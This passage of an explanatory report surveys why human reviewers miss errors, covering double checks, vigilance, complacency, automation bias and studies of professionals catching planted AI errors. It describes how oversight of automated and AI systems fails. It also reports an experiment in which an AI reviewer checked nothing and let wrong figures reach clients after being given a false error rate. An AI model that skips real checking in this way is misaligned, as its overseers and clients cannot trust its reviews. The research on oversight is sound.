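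Where policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second look is most useful. They may also have double-checked at quieter moments, since they did it more often when they weren't doing another task at the same time. The researchers adjusted for this, but an observational study can't rule out other such differences.

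Earlier research on double checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduce harm to patients.

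Randomised simulations are somewhat more encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned pairs of nurses treating a simulated patient to either single or double checks. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check caught a planted dosing error, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single checks. Double-checking helped, but two-thirds of the pairs assigned to it still missed the error.

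In a larger set of simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs that checked independently. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair missed 33.7% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses.

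Errors that are hard to catch explain only part of that correlation. Some nurses also checked less carefully when they had a partner, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with under five years of experience caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs. That drop could be chance, but correlation alone can't explain it, because two nurses who check as carefully together as they do alone would catch at least as many errors as either would. More directly, these nurses caught about a quarter more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. More experienced nurses improved from 63% alone to 83% in pairs, so the whole benefit of the second check came from them.

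Double checks can fail completely under pressure. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes simulated emergencies in which 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, but the nurses corrected none of them. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that contained the error and approved it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed why nurses skip double-checks or do them less thoroughly. They list interruptions, heavy workloads, a shortage of second nurses and a belief that the risk is low. They add that each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, much as first officers hesitate to correct captains.

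### Two readings of one mammogram

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each breast-screening mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, many centres have a third person or a panel decide, which is called arbitration.

Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of screening at 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the centres detected. This percentage is a share of all detected cancers, so it doesn't measure how often the second reader caught a cancer the first had missed. The cancers that only the second reader spotted tended to be smaller and less advanced, so finding them early may have mattered less on average.

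The second reading also reduced false alarms. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.8% of the women. Recalling every woman either reader picked out would have raised this to 6.2%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.1%. Arbitration used disagreement between the readers to identify doubtful cases and gave those cases more attention, so double reading could find more cancers with fewer recalls. A second checker who could overrule the first would only have moved the threshold for recall up or down.

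Double reading of mammograms works only if the readers disagree when they should. Some English centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others show it. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2022), Jennifer Cooper and colleagues compared the two practices using data on more than a million women. When the first reader recalled a woman, a second reader who could see that decision was more likely to recall her too, and a recall on which both readers agree never reaches arbitration. Centres with blinded second readers recalled fewer women, with no clear difference in how many cancers they found. Of the women they recalled, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% at the other centres. The difference is small, and Cooper and colleagues warn that the centres may have differed in other ways.

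### Four examiners and one wrong match

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared an image of it with the FBI, whose computer returned 20 possible matches. An FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to one of the 20, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

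In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A fourth examiner, appointed by the court to give an independent opinion, also declared a match. On the same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

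Fingerprint examiners rarely declare false matches in tests. If each of the four had a 0.1% chance of doing so, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all four would wrongly match the same pair would be one in a trillion. But their judgements were related, because all four examined the same hard case. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Justice Department Inspector General, 2006) found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's. The computer had searched a database of tens of millions of people for the closest resemblance, so it was likely to turn up a lookalike.

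The later examiners also knew what the first had decided. The Inspector General criticised the FBI examiners for reasoning backwards, because after seeing Mayfield's print they "found" features in the blurred crime-scene print that had not been apparent before. A verifier who starts with both prints and a colleague's verdict can easily do the same. Rank may have added to the pressure to agree. In his report for the FBI on an international review of the error (2004), Robert Stacey noted that the first examiner was a highly respected supervisor and that disagreement was not an expected response.

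The FBI Laboratory later introduced blind verification for some cases. This should help, since independent second examiners caught every false match in the 2011 test by Ulery and colleagues. However, a blind verifier in the Mayfield case would still have faced two very similar prints, and few pairs in a test are likely to be as misleading as the closest lookalike among the prints of tens of millions of people. The verifier must also be unable to guess the first verdict. If a laboratory sends only its matches for a second examination, every verifier knows that the first examiner found a match, even if nobody tells them.

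## Why do people miss the errors of a system that is usually right?

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, points out that engineers automate tasks in industrial plants and aircraft because they consider people unreliable at them, and then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But watching for something that rarely happens is among the tasks people do worst. And if the engineers chose a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't redo its decisions in time to check them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

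Experiments before and after Bainbridge's paper give several reasons why people are so bad at monitoring. Some apply to any long or dull search, while others apply only when people share the work with a machine.

### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and responded whenever it made a double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points over the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

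Mackworth's volunteers had to notice each signal as it happened and couldn't look again, much like an overseer watching a running system. Someone who approves written outputs one at a time can reread them, so the clock test is weaker evidence about that kind of review.

### Complacency

Most people who oversee a machine also have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied 40 people in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of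 its failures than the others did. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either system.

An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. At high reliability the system corrected 14 of them and left two for the person, and at low reliability it corrected nine and left seven. People whose system alternated between the two levels caught more than 80% of its failures after the first 40 minutes, while the catch rate stayed low for people whose system's reliability was constant. For the last 20 minutes the researchers turned the automation off. People who had used the constant system then improved, but they did not catch up with those who had used the alternating one.

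The researchers explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer that people form an opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and that the opinion becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. Someone who approves an AI agent's harmless requests for permission all day might settle into a similar routine.

In this experiment, people became complacent when the system behaved consistently, whether its reliability was high or low. People using a system whose reliability was constantly low, which failed on seven of 16 faults, did not do significantly better than people using one whose reliability was constantly high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that high reliability causes complacency, as is often claimed. However, each group had only about six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Even the more reliable system caught only 87.5%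 of faults, so the results don't show how people treat a system that is right 99% of the time.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the effect in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in luggage and signs of cancer.

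People may miss the target because they get into the habit of pressing "no" and notice it too late. In one set of experiments, the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. But it persisted in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, so haste is at most part of the explanation.

Training doesn't remove the effect either. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned the job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 experienced radiologists at an American hospital, who agreed to have test cases mixed into their normal work. Over nine months, they were given 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not, which raised the share of cancers in their workflow from about 0.3% to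 about 1%. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

The two readings also took place in different settings, and everyone in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not have run both readings in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

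One kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are not. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often catches an AI system's misspelled names might similarly overlook its first invented court case.

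The effect comes mainly from people demanding more evidence. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

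A higher threshold also means fewer false alarms. In Evans and colleagues' study, the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the study's rates mean that for every 1,000 women, ten of them with cancer, radiologists using their laboratory standards would find about two more cancers and raise about 70 more false alarms than they would in the clinic. Many patients might accept the extra false alarms to have those cancers found, but it isn't obvious that the radiologists in the clinic were simply careless.

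The effect may be weaker in people who review AI output. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, and few reviewers get such feedback at work. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses, and people start to count borderline cases as targets once real targets become rare. A reviewer who did this would reject more correct work as the AI system improved.

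### Automation bias

People can also make errors by relying on a machine when they have better evidence available, which is called automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a harmless shadow because the software marked it.

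In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. They put 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Half had only gauges. The other half also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and were told that the aid was not perfect but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

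With the aid, students caught only 59% of the events it missed, though they could catch 97% without it. This comparison covers only those events, so it doesn't show that students did worse with the aid overall.

Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. A warning message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots who noticed the message then shut down the engine, although they had said that a message alone would not justify this. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Shutting down an engine on weak evidence may be sensible if ignoring a real fire would be far worse, but that can't explain the false memories.

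### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete for their attention, people shift it from the task the machine handles to the ones they must do themselves. They look at the raw information less often, so they miss faults the machine did not report and evidence that its advice is wrong. As long as nothing bad happens, they have no reason to change this habit.

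This account explains why complacency disappeared in the flight simulation when people had only the gauges to watch. It also covers people who look at information without taking it in. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, participants called up the information that contradicted the machine but followed the machine anyway. Recording whether a reviewer opened a document would not detect this kind of error.

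Mackworth's volunteers and the people searching for tools missed targets even though they had only one task and no machine to rely on, so competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation.

### Is it rational to check less?

Checking takes time, so someone who checks a reliable system less may be using that time well. Consider an example from Lijo. An AI system drafts a brief with nine financial figures. Looking up one figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. If a share *q* of drafts contains an error, skipping the check costs an average of 600*q* minutes per draft. Assuming that a full check finds every error, it pays only if

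600*q* > 27, which means *q* > 4.5%

If 10% of drafts contain an error, skipping the check wastes an average of 60 minutes per draft, so the reviewer should check everything. If only 2% do, skipping it wastes an average of 12 minutes, and a full check would take 15 minutes longer than the time it saves.

A reviewer can also check part of a draft. In Lijo's search model, each further minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error, and the reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute on average. At the costs that give Lijo's 0.85% threshold (five minutes on average to find an error, 600 if it is missed), the best checking time is 5 · ln(*q* / 0.0085) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm, and zero below the threshold. The formula gives these results:

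| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

When the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, an ideal reviewer's catch rate falls from 92% to 15%. The improvement saves time, but the client receives as many errors as before. A low catch rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that a reviewer is careless.

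The low-prevalence effect is fairly consistent with this account. Evans and colleagues call it "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, since it usually makes sense to doubt reports of very rare things. But a rational reviewer would look harder when a miss would do serious harm, and people may not be able to. A researcher explains in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that telling yourself a search is important does little to change how you search.

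Complacency fits the flight simulation results less well. The alternating system caught 72% of faults on average, between the 56% and 88% of the two constant systems. If people had matched their effort to the average error rate, the alternating group's own catch rate would also have fallen between those of the other two groups. Instead, it was much higher than both. It's reasonable to check an unpredictable system more often, because its current error rate is unknown, but that doesn't explain why people whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than people whose system missed two.

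A wish to save time also doesn't easily explain automation bias. The students in the simulated cockpit had accurate gauges in front of them, so checking the aid's advice took little more than a moment's attention.

Lijo tested the cost model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people, and stated the costs in its instructions. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews if the rate was 2%, and checked every figure in all reviews if the rate was 10% or higher. It seldom checked only some of the figures. Lijo then told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only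 when it hadn't looked up such a line.

Telling the AI to treat the stated record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing. The experiment shows that a reviewer who follows the cost calculation will do badly if it starts from a wrong error rate. It can't show whether people follow that calculation, and an AI reviewer with written costs doesn't get bored or have fuel to manage.

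### What the cost model leaves out

In the model, how much to check depends on the error rate, which reviewers usually don't know. Their experience can mislead them, because they see only the errors they catch. Suppose 6% of drafts contain an error and a reviewer looks up about half the figures in each. The reviewer will find an error in about 3% of drafts. If they take 3% as the true rate, they will conclude that full checks aren't worth the time, although at 6% they are. If they then check less, they will find even fewer errors, and the system will seem to have improved.

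Someone has to audit drafts thoroughly to break this circle. Lijo's rule requires about 67 error-free drafts for the 4.5% threshold. Until then, it is safer to trust the system too little than too much. If the system errs more than 8.5% of the time, then using the table's figures, a reviewer who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time lost to missed errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven minutes.

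The model also leaves out false alarms. It assumes that reviewers can look as closely as they choose for as long as they like, but Mackworth's experiments suggest that people can't sustain close attention indefinitely.

Finally, the reviewer in the model weighs the 27 minutes a full check takes against all 600 minutes lost to a missed error, but in practice somebody else often loses the 600 minutes. If a reviewer bears only a tenth of that loss, a full check is worth their while only when the system is wrong more than 45% of the time, so skipping nearly every check could be in their own interest. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to banks. Asked for the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives. These answers are opinions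 rather than measurements, and the two risks are hard to tell apart at work because a reviewer who trusts the machine too much and one who is paid for speed will both approve its output without looking.

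## How often do experts correct an AI's wrong answer?

Many of the experiments behind the idea of automation bias used students and simulated cockpits. More recently, researchers have given doctors, teachers and other professionals answers that seemed to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. In most of the tests where a catch rate can be calculated, professionals corrected fewer than half of the errors. But the rate varies widely with the person and the type of error, and several studies found that AI advice helped far more often than it hurt.

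*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
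|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The five people in the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But five people are too few to show precisely how much experience helps.

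The percentages for wrong suggestions slightly understate how often the radiologists caught the error, because they don't count cases where a radiologist rejected the wrong grade but then chose another wrong one. The radiologists scored around 80% with correct advice and would probably have done worse with no advice, so the drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice.

The radiologists also disagreed with about one in five of the AI's correct suggestions. If they graded 1,000 mammograms at these rates, and the AI was wrong on 300 of them, the same proportion as in the test, the inexperienced radiologists would correct 59 errors and introduce 142. That would leave 383 errors, compared with 300 for the AI alone. The very experienced radiologists, who did best, would correct 137 and introduce 124, leaving 287, which is barely better than the AI alone. Some of the errors they introduced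 may have been small differences in grade, which matter less than a missed cancer.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how much harm this does in routine screening. A real system would make fewer mistakes, though people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

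### Would the person have been wrong anyway?

Someone who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it. To find out how often the AI causes the error, researchers need to know how people judge the same cases on their own.

In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the AI, as the trade news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

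An AI's false alarms can also mislead people, though perhaps not the most experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

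In a simulation with family doctors, much of their agreement with an AI's wrong diagnoses would have happened even if they hadn't seen them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

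The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Overall, these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors without it also had no reference works or other diagnostic aids, so the comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit.

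### Teachers and a mark of five out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals treat a machine's mistake differently from a colleague's. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to one of four versions of a marking task. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list next to the exercise labelled each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect.

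In the "harsh" version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the "lenient" version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points off.

| Version | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
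|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's made teachers' final marks worse. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label put their final marks 0.30 points further from the correct mark, an increase of 22% over the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, though that result is imprecise. An analysis of all the teachers together confirmed that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

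The AI label had a small effect compared with how much of the error remained under either label. The list showed the teachers which answers were right, so they had the information they needed to work out the mark. Yet in the harsh version, their marks were on average about half as far from the fair mark as the 5 was, and in the lenient version more than half as far. A few teachers may have had defensible reasons for a different mark, but most of the problem seems to come from seeing someone else's answer, whoever gave it. Sánchez cites a similar experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

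It isn't clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings could reflect their decisions instead of causing them.

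Experts who checked AI scores for teaching videos also had more trouble with harsh scores. Dong and colleagues report that the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors overall, disagreeing with overly generous scores in 51% of ratings and with overly harsh ones in 40%. The researchers planted only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones, so the difference could easily come from the particular errors they chose.

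### Doctors who could have tested the advice

A reviewer who can't tell whether one piece of advice is right may still learn over time whether the adviser is reliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave doctors that chance in two experiments. An AI had supposedly classified 60 fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rate.

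In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was zero, but the doctors gave the drug 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest. They noticed neither that the labels were wrong nor that the drug didn't work.

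Following the labels also made it harder to discover that they were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to judge how often such patients recover without the drug. The same can happen in a hospital that always acts on an AI's warnings, because it never learns what would have happened otherwise.

These experiments don't show that doctors trust AI in particular, because no group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that were not described as coming from an AI. Doctors who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow it more closely. The task left out the medical history and test results doctors normally use. Vinas and colleagues note that most doctors learn to follow established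 classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult a language model's suggestions while working through six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted medically important errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those who received unaltered suggestions.

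So even trained doctors could be misled by bad advice. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether training helped. It also compared bad advice only with good advice, so, like the mammography experiment, it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

### Some errors are much easier to spot

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) measured how catch rates differ between types of error. Their 2,784 participants were online workers, not experts. They checked whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves. Each participant saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

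Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure contained a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although a summary of the rules was on the screen. Difficult rules also led people to reject correct work. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

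An organisation that tested its reviewers only with typing mistakes would therefore learn little about how often they catch errors of substance.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts but also wrongly rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but more than half of the figures in the scored tables were wrong, which favours a suspicious reviewer.

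### Unedited drafts and invented references

People who use AI at work often have to check a long text in which nothing marks the error. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages in a simulated inbox, using drafts that an AI had supposedly written. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited, depending on the error.

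A doctor can edit the draft, for example by adding a friendlier greeting, and still miss the error. A clinic that counted edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch. The messages were simulated, so no patient was at risk, and the doctors couldn't draw on years of knowing the patient.

Invented references provide evidence from real work. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and authors who use them may copy the references without looking them up. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, reported on 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had found at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the papers, or roughly 1%. Both the authors and the reviewers, normally at least three per paper, had missed them. The conference's organisers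 responded that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research.

We can't calculate a miss rate from that 1%, because nobody knows how many invented references authors deleted before submission, or how many papers reviewers rejected because of them. It does show that an error can get past several readers, any of whom could have exposed it with a quick search. One search takes perhaps a minute, but a paper may have 60 references, and a reviewer who spends an hour looking them all up will nearly always find nothing wrong. Reviewers also generally see their job as judging the research and leave the references to the authors.

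### Studies that found benefits or little harm

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), AI advice improved doctors' answers. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, playing a patient with chest pain. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Before the advice, only 12% of the doctors correctly chose to send the patient to the emergency department. With the advice, their average score across the questions rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient.

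This study shows that doctors will accept good advice even if it contradicts an answer they have already given. It can't show how often they reject bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and used only one patient's case. Goh and colleagues mention that by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes responded to the emergency question with a recommendation for a heart test within two to three days, an answer the study counts as wrong. Doctors this willing to change their minds might have followed that advice too.

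In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. In 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%), mostly borderline cases, they had been right without the AI and were wrong with it. That 4.1% is a share of all readings, including the many in which the AI was presumably right. If the AI gave wrong advice in only 50 readings, for example, 33 new errors would mean that it misled the doctors in most of those 50.

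AI advice may therefore improve results overall even if people rarely catch its mistakes. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested this with a system that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The participants were 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, and 54 students. The AI's feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong, and it did not help students on images that showed an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study, which was appropriate given how often it was wrong.

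### What separates the results

Experience helped in both studies that compared junior and senior readers of scans, but the most experienced groups were very small, and seniority doesn't help with every task. Goulas and colleagues found the clearest deference to harsh AI marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences from other teachers were uncertain. Medical training gave the doctors in the drug experiments no knowledge of the disease, which was fictitious. Experience probably helps people catch an AI's errors mainly when it lets them see the right answer for themselves, as a senior radiologist might on a brain scan.

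Ease of checking also matters, as the gap between 82% and 31% in the emissions study shows. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with finding cancers and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that the software has marked, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez says nobody has directly tested this hypothesis. It also can't be the whole explanation, because people miss errors even when they could easily check for them. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them, and invented references are easy to look up.

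Acting on a discovered error also takes effort. In the emissions study, some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. Beck and colleagues found that these people missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers in such a system may suspect some of the errors they let through but not want to deal with them.

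The share of wrong answers was high in nearly all of these tests. It was 25% in the comparison of teaching-video scores, 30% in the mammography test, 43% in the X-ray study and 57% in the scored part of the emissions study, so we can learn little from them about how people review a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Briefly changing the error rate made no difference in the emissions study, where participants who began with three wrong figures treated the next seven much like those who began with three right ones. But ten tables are too few to produce the complacency that appeared after about 20 minutes in the flight simulation.

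People may also judge an AI's answer differently if they have already given their own. The radiologists in the mammography test saw the AI's suggestion as they graded each image. The teaching-video experts recorded their own scores first, and when they later revised a score next to a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the false score. But none of these studies randomly varied whether the person or the AI answered first, so the difference could come from the tasks or the people. Answering first does not fully protect people from the AI's errors, since the radiographers and students in the X-ray study had also given their own answers before they saw the AI's. It does leave a record, which a hospital could use to count how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

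## How well do people supervise AI agents that take actions?

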